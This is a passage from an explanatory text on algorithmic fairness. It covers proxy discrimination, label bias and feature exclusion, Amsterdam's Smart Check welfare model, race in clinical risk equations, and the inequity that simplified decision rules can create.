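A model may be able to infer someone's group without using that information. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes a feature's capacity to recreate the protected attribute from the model's use of that feature. Almost any feature has some of this capacity, so an auditor who looked only for capacity could accuse nearly every model of proxy discrimination. Tschantz also describes a closer link, in which a model uses a feature because of its capacity. The district model is a clear example, since the district predicts past approvals only by revealing the group.

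The résumé studies have conflicting results on whether language models use the group membership they can infer. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each résumé with an otherwise identical one that lacked the added details. On average, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points, with Chinese men usually ranked highest and Indian candidates lowest. Chen and Xiao, however, found that their models' scores for minority candidates and otherwise identical Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

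Chen and Xiao also showed how a test can create the appearance of discrimination. When a model had to pick one of two résumés, it usually picked whichever came first, and the results implied that minority candidates were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones. The disparity disappeared when the model was allowed to declare a tie. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and ran each comparison in both orders, so this problem does not explain the Singapore result. The two studies used different models, countries and clues, so language models may well use group information in some settings and ignore it in others.

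### When a feature has its own bearing on the decision

In a variant of the district example, the model predicts repayment and, unlike before, the district itself has a bearing on the outcome. In district 1, where a large employer has closed, 44% of applicants in each group would repay, and in district 2, 56% would. A model given only the district makes the same predictions as before, with the same 7.2-point gap in average scores and the same 60-point gap at a cutoff of 50%.

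The two cases differ only within the groups. In the first, a member of group A had a 60% chance of approval in either district. In the second, a member's chance of repaying differs by 12 points between districts. To tell the cases apart, the lender has to compare people from the same group, which it can't do if it has deleted group membership from its files as well as from the model.

Many features reveal group membership but also help predict the outcome in their own right. American car insurers, for example, set premiums partly using scores based on credit histories. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007) found that these scores differed by race and ethnicity, which probably affected the premiums each group paid, but that they also predicted the risk of claims within each group. It estimated the scores' effect as a proxy for race and ethnicity at 1.1% for African-Americans and 0.7%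 for Hispanics, and concluded that most of their predictive power did not come from this proxy effect. The FTC could not build an alternative score that predicted risk as well with smaller differences between groups.

Consumer and civil rights groups rejected the report. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) cited a Missouri study that found race to be the most predictive factor in a person's insurance score, and objected that the FTC relied on handpicked data. According to the trade news site insideARM, one of the five commissioners dissented, saying she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set".

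Data quality aside, both findings can be true. The Missouri study measured how well race predicts the score, while the FTC measured how well the score predicts claims among people of the same race. The disagreement is about which of these should determine whether insurers may use the score.

The argument for keeping a feature that reveals group membership is that it separates people who differ in risk. In car insurance, removing it would make careful drivers, including those in the disadvantaged group, pay more to cover other people's claims. The argument against is that a feature can predict an outcome within each group and still be unfair. Because arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, living in a heavily patrolled district predicts arrest for residents of every race. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) objects more broadly to features such as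 frequent changes of address, arguing that organisations treat them as signs of unreliability when in practice they measure poverty, migration or caring for relatives.

The FTC's comparison within groups seems the right first test, because there is little reason to use a feature that fails it. Passing means less when the outcome data is less trustworthy, but insurance claims are at least a fairly direct record of what an insurer pays.

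The same dispute arises in hiring. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that membership of a robotics club may indicate technical interest as well as being male. They doubt that this explains their results, because the groups ranked in much the same order for male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. In another test with four models, they varied only the candidate's stated language. The Chinese-associated version won most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

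*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) defines proxy discrimination as using a neutral-looking feature as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, and notes that definitions vary. The United States has no clear legal test for such features, according to Fagan (2025) in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much proxy power a decision tool may have. A cap would be easy to check, but one that measured only how well the features reveal the group would treat the two versions of the district example alike.

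### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department tried from the start to avoid features that reveal group membership. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to select benefit applications for investigation, which caseworkers were doing. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports had revealed that a fraud model in Rotterdam scored welfare recipients on their mental health history, relationships and languages. Amsterdam wanted to do better, and gave journalists its code and test results. They published their findings in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

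Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, because they can act as a proxy for ethnicity. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

The first version, tested in 2022, wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The features may have revealed nationality. For instance, migrants plausibly have more addresses on file. Past investigators may also have judged migrants more harshly, which would make this a case of label bias too.

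The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the rest it did the reverse. In the original district example, weights that brought both groups' past approval rates to 50% would make the model predict 50% in both districts. Reweighting therefore makes a proxy less useful to a model without removing it. Reweighting required the city to know applicants' nationality, even though the model never received it.

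The correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the test data. But when the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

| Stage | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
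| Reweighted model, test data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The reasons for the reversal remain unclear. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports notes that this mismatch could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the errors shifted from one group to another. With so few applications, some of the shift may be chance. Weights that balance one set of applicants also may not balance the next.

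Reweighting also did not help every group. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the difference grew after reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background could leave some groups, such as migrant women, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect.

Which group the first model treated worse also depended on the fairness measure. The model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (39.6% of those flagged, against 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants). Reweighting widened the gap on this second measure. Before the pilot, the city stated in its Algorithm Register entry titled *Researchworthiness* that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

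The pilot also produced more investigations, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000. De Zwart considered the project a bad idea that no technical adjustment could fix. According to the Pulitzer Center, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about ending it because the work went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers' mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

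## When adding or removing a feature helps or harms

Amsterdam left postcodes out of its model to make it fairer. Removing a feature usually makes a model worse at predicting its target, but if the target is biased, the removal can make the model better at predicting the construct behind the target. Leaving out a feature, even race, can also harm the group that the omission was supposed to protect.

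### When a model predicts better without a feature

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when an extra feature does damage. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, such as whether a person commits another crime, and $\tilde Y$ the proxy target, such as whether police arrest that person again. A developer has features $X$ and is considering adding another, $Z$. The best possible models of the proxy are

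$$m(X) = E[\tilde Y \mid X] \quad \text{and} \quad m(X,Z) = E[\tilde Y \mid X, Z].$$

The theorem gives the difference between their average squared errors on the true outcome:

$$E[(m(X,Z) - Y)^2] - E[(m(X) - Y)^2] = A - 2C,$$

$$A = E[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde Y \mid X)] - E[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde Y \mid X, Z)], \qquad C = E[\mathrm{Cov}(m(X,Z), Y \mid X)].$$

$A$ is how much $Z$ reduces the error on the proxy, and it is never negative. $C$ measures whether the new predictions rise with the true outcome among people with the same $X$. If $C$ is zero or negative and adding $Z$ changes the predictions, they become worse at predicting the true outcome, even though a developer who looks only at the proxy will see an improvement.

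The condition is simpler when the model is linear in the new feature, so that $m(X,Z) = f(X) + cZ$. The developer should then drop $Z$ if, among people with the same $X$, it is uncorrelated with the true outcome or its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs.

This rule is cautious, because a feature can do harm even when both correlations have the same sign. Let $c^*$ be the weight that $Z$ would get in a linear model of the true outcome. The difference in squared error then works out as

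$$c\,(c - 2c^*)\,E[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid X)],$$

which is positive whenever $c$ is more than twice $c^*$ (taking both as positive). So a feature that points in the right direction still makes the model worse if the model gives it more than double the weight it deserves. At the other extreme, if the proxy is just the true outcome plus noise unrelated to any of the features, then $c = c^*$ and the usual advice to include everything is correct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for non-linear models too.

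### Neighbourhood, policing and arrests

Suppose police make an arrest for one in two offences in a heavily policed neighbourhood and one in five in a lightly policed one. In both neighbourhoods, residents with a criminal record commit an average of six offences a year. If one person from each neighbourhood was arrested twice last year, their arrests suggest that the person from the heavily policed neighbourhood committed about four offences and the other about ten.

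People's behaviour only partly persists from year to year, so suppose that each person's offending next year falls halfway between last year's figure and the average. The person in the heavily policed area would then commit five offences and the other person eight. If each area's arrest rate stays the same, they can expect 2.5 and 1.6 arrests respectively. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but anyone who reads its score as a risk of crime will rank the two in the wrong order. Without the neighbourhood, the model gives both people the same score, which is also wrong, but less so than reversing their order.

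Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe the same situation with a linear model in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Four coefficients give the strength of the links: $\alpha$ for the effect of neighbourhood policing on arrests, $\beta$ for the effect of neighbourhood on offending, $\gamma$ for the effect of offending on arrests, and $\delta$ for the persistence of offending over time. They show in the supplement that when neighbourhood has no effect on offending ($\beta = 0$), its covariance with future offending among people with equal arrest records is $-\alpha\gamma\delta$, while its covariance with future arrests is positive.

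If the other three links all have a strength of 0.4, these covariances are −0.064 and 0.31. The average squared error in predicting offending is then 0.98 without the neighbourhood and 1.14 with it. Giving everyone the average score would produce an error of 1, so the model that includes the neighbourhood is worse than no model. The two covariances have the same sign once $\beta$ rises above about 0.09, but including the neighbourhood still increases the error until $\beta$ reaches about 0.38.

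### Two case studies

To try this on real records, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another that also knew whether the arrest took place in a high-policing district. Nobody has a record of who actually offended again, so they simulated it with the formula

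$$\Pr(\text{offends}) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\!\left(-1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\,\text{age} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{past arrests} + \rho Z\right),$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a high-policing district and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. The value of $\rho$ sets how much likelier, or less likely, people arrested in those districts are to offend again than others with the same age and arrest record.

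The researchers tried values of $\rho$ from −2 to 2. The model without location ranked people by their risk of offending more accurately when $\rho$ was negative, but the model with location did better once $\rho$ was sufficiently positive. The simulation cannot show which case applies in that county, because the researchers chose $\rho$ themselves. They also set the effects of age and past arrests to roughly match those in the rearrest data, so all of the label bias in the simulation is in location. In reality, a long arrest record may also partly reflect heavy policing.

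The second case study includes a measure of the true outcome. It uses synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released to imitate the real data from their study of the care-management algorithm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical costs, one with 150 predictors covering demographics, current health and past spending, and one with only the 128 that described current health. They then checked how many of each model's highest-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

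The model with 128 predictors found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. A plausible reason is that a model that uses past spending ranks a patient who saw many doctors last year above an equally sick one who saw few.

This is better evidence than the arrest study, though the researchers removed past spending and demographics together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse. The measure of need also depends on diagnosis, which tends to favour patients with better access to care. If anything, that should have helped the larger model, so its worse performance is more convincing.

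### Assumptions the data cannot check

A developer can use the training data to calculate a feature's correlation with the proxy, but not with the true outcome, because the developer is using the proxy in place of missing data on that outcome. Deciding whether to drop the feature therefore requires an assumption about how the recorded outcomes came about.

Outside evidence can make the assumption more or less believable. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after accounting for how much people sped. This supports a link between neighbourhood and enforcement, but the theorem depends on how neighbourhood relates to serious crime among people with the same arrest record, which the study doesn't establish.

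Measuring the true outcome for a small sample can help in choosing features, as it can in choosing a target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using the sample to compare models with different features, even if it is too small to train a model. If the true outcome can't be measured, they recommend simulating it under a range of assumptions, as they did for arrests, to see whether the choice of features depends on those assumptions. They also advise particular caution about features with no direct bearing on the risk, which favours criteria that a specialist can interpret and defend.

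The theorem also implies that passing a test like the one the FTC used for credit-based insurance scores doesn't always justify keeping a feature in other settings. The FTC asked whether a score predicts claims among people of the same race. In the policing example, neighbourhood would pass a similar test for predicting arrests, but removing it would still improve the model.

### Features recorded less reliably for one group

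Leaving out a feature can also do harm, even when the target is well chosen, if another feature means something different for each group. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 200 with a family history of some cancer. The risk is 10% for people with a family history and 5% for everyone else. Doctors record every family history in group A but only 50 of the 200 in group B, perhaps because they ask less often or because patients know less about their relatives.

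In group A, "no history recorded" now means a risk of 5%. In group B it means 5.8%, because 150 of those 950 people do have a family history. A model that doesn't use group as a feature predicts 5.4% for everyone with no history recorded, which is too high for A and too low for B. The table shows the results if a clinic can screen 600 people and picks those with the highest predicted risk, breaking ties at random.

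| What the model knows | People screened from group B | Expected cancers among those screened |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded family history | 240 (40%) | 44 |
| Recorded family history and group | 400 (67%) | 45 |
| True family history | 300 (50%) | 50 |

Adding the group label corrects the average risk, but the model still cannot identify the 150 people whose family history is missing. It now ranks everyone in group B with no recorded history above everyone in group A with none. With better records, the model would find more cancers and would not need the group label.

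Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2023), in *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities*, looked for this problem in colorectal cancer. Their cohort was 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, recruited mostly at community health centres in the south-eastern United States. Black participants developed the disease more often than White participants, but were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%).

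White participants who reported a family history of colorectal cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years as White participants who didn't. For Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so a reported family history was essentially useless for predicting their risk. Zink and colleagues compared a model built on standard risk factors with one that also included race and allowed the effect of family history to differ by race. Black people made up 69% of the cohort. They were 66.1% of the higher-risk half according to the model without race, which underestimated their risk, and 74.4% according to the model with race.

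Unreliable records are probably only part of the explanation. Suppose that 20% of Black participants had a family history but only 6% reported it, and that a true history raised everyone's risk by 74%. Those who reported one would still have a risk about 57% higher than the rest, because most of the rest would have no family history. For that difference to fall to zero, some reported histories would also have to be wrong, or family history would have to matter less for other reasons, such as differences in screening.

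Most of the change in who counted as high risk must also have come from elsewhere, because so few people reported a family history. Among participants who reported none, the odds of developing the disease were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for White participants. A model without race missed that difference, whatever its cause. Including race improved the risk ranking only slightly, however. Among Black participants, the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611, and at those values neither model is much good at telling who will get cancer. Zink and colleagues say that doctors should pursue better data collection alongside race corrections or in place of them.

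### The case for and against race in clinical equations

Doctors use equations to estimate a patient's risk or organ function from a few measurements, and for decades some of these equations have included race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from race-based equations.

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022), the economist Charles Manski argues that removing race from risk assessments would harm patients of all races. He assumes a doctor who wants the best result for each patient and gives the same care to patients with the same recorded characteristics. Learning one more fact about these patients cannot worsen the best achievable result, because the doctor can still treat them all alike. The result improves if the fact shows that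 some of them need different care. For example, suppose a treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 10%, and a group of similar patients has an average risk of 8%. A third of them are Black, with a risk of 12%, and the rest are White, with a risk of 6%. A doctor who ignores race treats none of them, including the Black patients who would benefit.

Supporters of race-free equations object that race is a social category with no biological basis. Manski replies that race doesn't have to be biological to be useful. A family history of breast cancer predicts the disease partly because relatives share genes and partly because they live in similar surroundings, and doctors use it without separating the two influences. Some physicians ask for a plausible causal mechanism before an equation uses race. Manski similarly replies that prediction requires only a statistical association.

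That answer can be wrong when the target is biased. In the policing example, neighbourhood is strongly associated with arrests, but using it makes predictions of crime worse. Recognising the problem requires some understanding of what causes arrests. Manski acknowledges that many algorithms predict the wrong target, and quotes advice from Obermeyer and others to focus on fixing the target rather than the inputs. This is good advice where a better target exists.

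His argument also assumes that one patient's care does not affect another's, which is reasonable for a cholesterol pill but not for a donated kidney.

Other objections concern how doctors use race-based calculators with patients. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, LaShyra Nolen, a doctor in Boston, describes a heart-risk calculator whose options for race were "Black, White, or other." Race can be hard to find in patients' files, so she had to ask or guess. A hurried doctor's guess is an unreliable feature, and the three options group together people with very different ancestries and lives. Critics also worry that such calculators encourage doctors and patients to think of racial differences in health as innate. Manski considers patients' distrust understandable, given the history of race in American medicine, but does not think it should prevent more accurate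 predictions. He knows of no research on how many patients object.

### How much patients gain from including race

Both sides may overestimate how much including race affects treatment. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) measures how it changes decisions. Sharad Goel, one of the three researchers behind the feature-exclusion theorem, also worked on the paper. It takes three established American risk models that include race and averages over race to produce versions without it.

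The versions without race were clearly less accurate for minority patients. For instance, they underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. But a better estimate helps a patient only if it changes the decision. Coots and colleagues count the benefit of treating someone who has the disease as 1 and the downside of treating anyone as $t$. Treating a person with risk $r$ gains $r - t$ on average, so a doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above $t$.

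Suppose the threshold for prescribing statins is a 7.5% risk, and a patient's risk is 8.5% but the model without race estimates it at 7%. The patient goes untreated and loses 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01, a hundredth of the benefit of treating one person with the disease. Patients whose risk is far above the threshold would lose more if they went untreated, but both models usually recommend treatment for them. The table gives benefits per 10,000 people, in units of one correctly treated or screened case.

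| Decision | Risk threshold | Same recommendation from both models | Benefit without race | Extra benefit from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gain did not exceed 17 per 10,000 for any disease or racial group. So Manski's argument seems right about the direction of the effect in these cases, but the effect is small.

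The gains from including race are larger when treatment is scarce. Coots and colleagues considered a hypothetical shortage in which only the riskiest quarter of people, those with a heart-disease risk above 12%, could have statins. Including race then gained Black patients about 80 per 10,000, on top of 533 without it. This cutoff was well above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so patients who fell below it missed out on more benefit. Lower-risk patients of other races lost out, because higher-risk Black patients now took priority over them.

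All of these figures depend on the accuracy of the models that include race. Coots and colleagues warn that if a difference in recorded disease comes from label bias, such as unequal diagnosis, including race could make the bias worse. For example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes model predicted doctors' diagnoses and underestimated risk even with race as an input.

### Kidney function

Including race in the equation for kidney function moved Black patients down the transplant waiting list. Doctors use the equation to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, based on the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. In 1999, researchers modified it to adjust Black patients' results. The researchers relied on studies with few Black participants and a false theory about racial differences in creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based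 kidney test* (2026).

ConsultantLive puts the resulting increase in Black patients' estimates at about 16 to 18%. A hospital might put patients on the transplant list once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test result as a White patient at 20 would then have an estimate of about 23 and would have to wait until their kidneys got worse.

In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. The American transplant network later required hospitals to use race-free estimates, and in January 2023 it told them to find Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. A study of transplants up to June 2025 found that more than 21,000 Black candidates had received credit, with a median of 1.7 years. Transplants for Black patients rose by 5.3 per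 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, according to the Inquirer. However, the total number of transplants was growing at the time, which would have made any loss to them harder to see.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. Some were not diagnosed with kidney disease until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to cite. Others could not prove they qualified. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible, but 104 of them lacked the necessary laboratory records and only 109 received credit. The remedy for a bad feature depended on old records, which were missing for many of the people it was meant to help. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, a proposal from the transplant network OPTN, would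 require hospitals to tell candidates whether they are eligible and the outcome of any application.

McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in decisions about medication as well. Doctors also increasingly measure cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle mass than creatinine does. Measuring it may be the best answer to the original problem, because it replaces an assumption about a patient's race with a measurement of the patient. This is consistent with Manski's argument, since he expects better measurements to make race redundant in some equations.

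### Heart disease

American heart-risk guidelines stopped using race to estimate risk in March 2026. Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that the PREVENT equations have replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which included race and had been in use since 2013. EBSCO notes that PREVENT omits race and adds kidney function, a marker of long-term blood sugar, and measures of social deprivation.

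Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) reports that PREVENT ranks patients about as well as the old equations and estimates risk more accurately in every demographic subgroup. PREVENT's estimates are typically 40 to 50% lower, so the guideline lowered the thresholds for treatment. It now advises doctors to recommend cholesterol-lowering drugs at a ten-year risk of 5% and says they can consider them from 3%.

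The PREVENT equations omit race and are more accurate for every group than the equations they replaced, which shows that an equation can improve on its predecessor without using race. Nolen writes that "once race was removed from the equation, the science got more accurate," but the developers made many other changes at the same time. The old equations used studies that enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990, while PREVENT draws on about 6 million people and has several new inputs. To measure the effect of removing race, researchers would have to fit the new equations to the same data with and without it.

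PREVENT may still capture some of the information that race carried. Nolen lists zip code, a possible proxy for ethnicity, among its inputs. This may be an advantage if living in a deprived area affects health directly and race was only a rough indicator of it. Ancestry also still has a role outside the equation. epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) lists "higher-risk ancestry" among the factors doctors should weigh for patients with a risk between 3% and 5%. Individual doctors, rather than a published formula, now decide how much ancestry matters, and their reasoning is harder to check.

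### Ratings of dialysis centres

Removing race can also change how institutions are rated. Medicare, the American public health insurer, rates dialysis centres on patient mortality, adjusted for the kinds of patients they treat. In July 2025 it stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one for patients beginning treatment for kidney failure. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation of the possible effects of losing this information, using records from 6,895 centres between 2017 and 2020.

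Without race and ethnicity, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, as did nearly 22% of those with the most disadvantaged patients. About 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. The gap in ratings between centres with more and fewer disadvantaged patients almost disappeared, although the care was the same.

These results suggest that the original formula predicted fewer deaths at centres with many Black patients. A centre with 20 deaths a year looks worse than average if the formula predicts 18, but better than average if the formula without race predicts 21. Which rating is fairer depends on why the original prediction was lower. If Black dialysis patients would survive longer given equal care, removing race could hide poor treatment. If the lower prediction came from flaws in the data, including race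 penalised these centres unfairly. The simulation cannot show which explanation is correct, and Medicare has not yet made clear how it will calculate future ratings. Kalli Koukounas Green, who led the study, warns that patients might choose a centre for its improved rating without knowing that only the formula had changed.

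## Simplified features, bins and rare characteristics

Organisations usually leave race out of an equation for reasons of fairness, but they also simplify records for other reasons. A college may drop admission essays because reading them is expensive, and a bank may prefer a scorecard with five questions because its staff can explain it to customers. Developers keep models simple so that they don't learn chance patterns in the training data. All of these choices group together people whom a fuller record would distinguish, and this can put a disadvantaged group further behind.

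### A model of merged applicants

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, set out a model of this effect. Each applicant has a full list of features $x$ and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The applicant's true quality $f(x)$ depends on the features alone, so two applicants with the same features are equally good whichever group they come from. The groups differ only in how often their members have good features. Let $\mu(x,A)$ be the share of all applicants who have features $x$ and belong to group A, and define $\mu(x,D)$ in the same way. The disadvantage condition is that whenever $f(x) > f(x')$,

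$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}.$$

In other words, the ratio of group A to group D rises with every step up in quality.

A simplified rule sorts applicants into cells and scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average quality. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if it puts at least some applicants of different quality in the same cell and defines each cell by fixing the values of certain features and leaving the rest open. Dropping a feature or using a short decision tree produces such cells. The decision-maker then admits applicants from the highest-scoring cell downwards until the places run out. In the model, efficiency is the average quality of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D.

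Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule has an alternative that does at least as well on both efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.

They also prove that if a rule ignores group membership and merges applicants of different quality, adding group membership makes the rule more efficient and less equitable at some admission rates, and never the reverse. Group membership improves efficiency only because the rule has merged these applicants. If the rule used the full features, knowing the group would not help, because group has no bearing on quality.

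### Admissions without essays

Suppose a college has 150 applicants who differ only in their essays. Applicants with strong essays have a quality of 0.9 and those with weak essays 0.5. Group A has 60 strong and 40 weak essays, and group D has 20 strong and 30 weak. The disadvantage condition holds because A outnumbers D by three to one among strong essays but only four to three among weak ones.

If the college stops reading essays, all 150 applicants fall into one cell, with an average quality of

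$$\frac{80 \times 0.9 + 70 \times 0.5}{150} = 0.713.$$

A college that knows each applicant's group can split this cell by group. The average is 0.74 for group A and 0.66 for group D, so a college that wants the best students will rank everyone in A above everyone in D. This puts the 20 applicants in group D who wrote strong essays below the 40 in group A who wrote weak ones.

The general proof of the theorem about group membership follows the same reasoning. If a cell contains the same lists of features for both groups, the disadvantage condition means more of A's members have the better lists. This makes A's average higher, so splitting the cell moves A up and D down.

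To prove that every simple rule has a better alternative, Kleinberg and Mullainathan look for a few applicants to move. If a cell mixes the two groups, they take some of its best group D applicants and rank them separately. These applicants are better than the cell's average, so admitting them earlier raises both efficiency and equity. The hardest case is a rule that already keeps the groups in separate cells. They show that, for at least one list of features, such a rule must score members of A higher than members of D. Moving a few of these D applicants up, or a few of the A applicants down, ranks them closer to their true quality and improves the rule.

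The table compares four ways for the college to fill 80 places. It draws lots whenever it cannot tell applicants apart.

| What the college uses | Expected number from group D | Average quality of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither essays nor group | 27 (33%) | 0.713 |
| Group only | 0 | 0.740 |
| Group, and essays from group D only | 34 (42%) | 0.738 |
| Everyone's essays | 20 (25%) | 0.900 |

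A college can read only group D's essays, admit the 20 strong writers and fill its other places by lottery. This does better on both measures than filling all 80 places by lottery. Reading everyone's essays improves quality far more, but it lowers group D's share from 33% to 25%, because fewer of its members wrote strong essays. So the theorem does not imply that restoring a missing feature will help the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give their own example in which ranking applicants on all their features is less equitable than a simple rule at some admission rates.

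### The better rule needs to know the group

The improved rule in the table uses group membership, as do the improved rules that Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct in their proof. Of two applicants with equally strong essays, the one from group D is certain of a place, while the one from group A enters a lottery. The model's measure of equity doesn't penalize this difference. It rises with group D's share of places, even when that share is already larger than the group's share of applicants.

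This limits where an organisation could use such a rule. A college may be free to favour applicants from poor areas or badly funded schools, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan are partly concerned with disadvantages of this kind. The law may forbid favouring groups defined by race or sex. For example, the U.S. Code (1995) allows employers to act on the results of professionally developed ability tests, within limits, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars them from adjusting the scores by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that lawmakers need to know what is lost under such a ban, so an analysis should first allow the variable, then examine the effect of prohibiting it.

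Using the improved rule also requires the information that the simplification removed. A college that dropped essays to save money, for example, would have to start reading some again. If nobody recorded the missing feature, knowing that a better rule exists is of little use.

The theorem about adding group membership has a more immediate consequence, because it shows that simplification creates an incentive to use group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record guessed it from race. A model can make similar guesses without anyone intending it if the remaining features reveal the group, as the district did in the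 lending example.

Group membership can even be a better predictor than a real qualification. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's constructions, an applicant is qualified if they have at least two of three skills. Suppose groups A and D are the same size, and 90% of A and 10% of D have each skill, independently of the others. If a college admits the half of applicants who have one particular skill, 91% of its class will be qualified, compared with 97% if it admits group A instead.

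### How widely the theorems apply

The disadvantage condition requires more than a difference in averages. In a two-feature example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, group A has the higher average quality (0.182 against 0.174). Group D has fewer applicants with the more important feature but more with the less important one. When a rule drops the less important feature, D has the higher average both among people with the remaining feature (0.83 against 0.72) and among those without it (0.050 against 0.047), so adding group membership to the rule helps D. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses within every subgroup.

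The condition is hard to check in a real case because it concerns true quality rather than a recorded outcome. The theorems also don't cover linear scores, which many lenders use, because a weighted sum of features isn't the average quality of a cell. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether similar results hold for linear scores.

According to a later theoretical paper, *Algorithm Design* (2021), leaving out group membership hurts every designer, however they weigh accuracy against fairness, only if the other features are "group-balanced". Roughly, this means that the best rule for each group makes fewer errors on that group than on the other. If one group has fewer errors under both rules, a designer who cares enough about the gap in errors may choose to make predictions worse for everyone to narrow it.

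*SoK* (2023), a review of conflicts between fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes an empirical study in which the trade-off between fairness and interpretability was complex and depended on the data. An organisation therefore has to examine its own case. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) proposes a statistical test for this and applies it to the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The analyst specifies which algorithms are permissible, and could exclude any that use group membership. The test checks whether the data support the existence of a permissible algorithm that is both fairer and more accurate than the current one.

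### Bins with the same mix of groups

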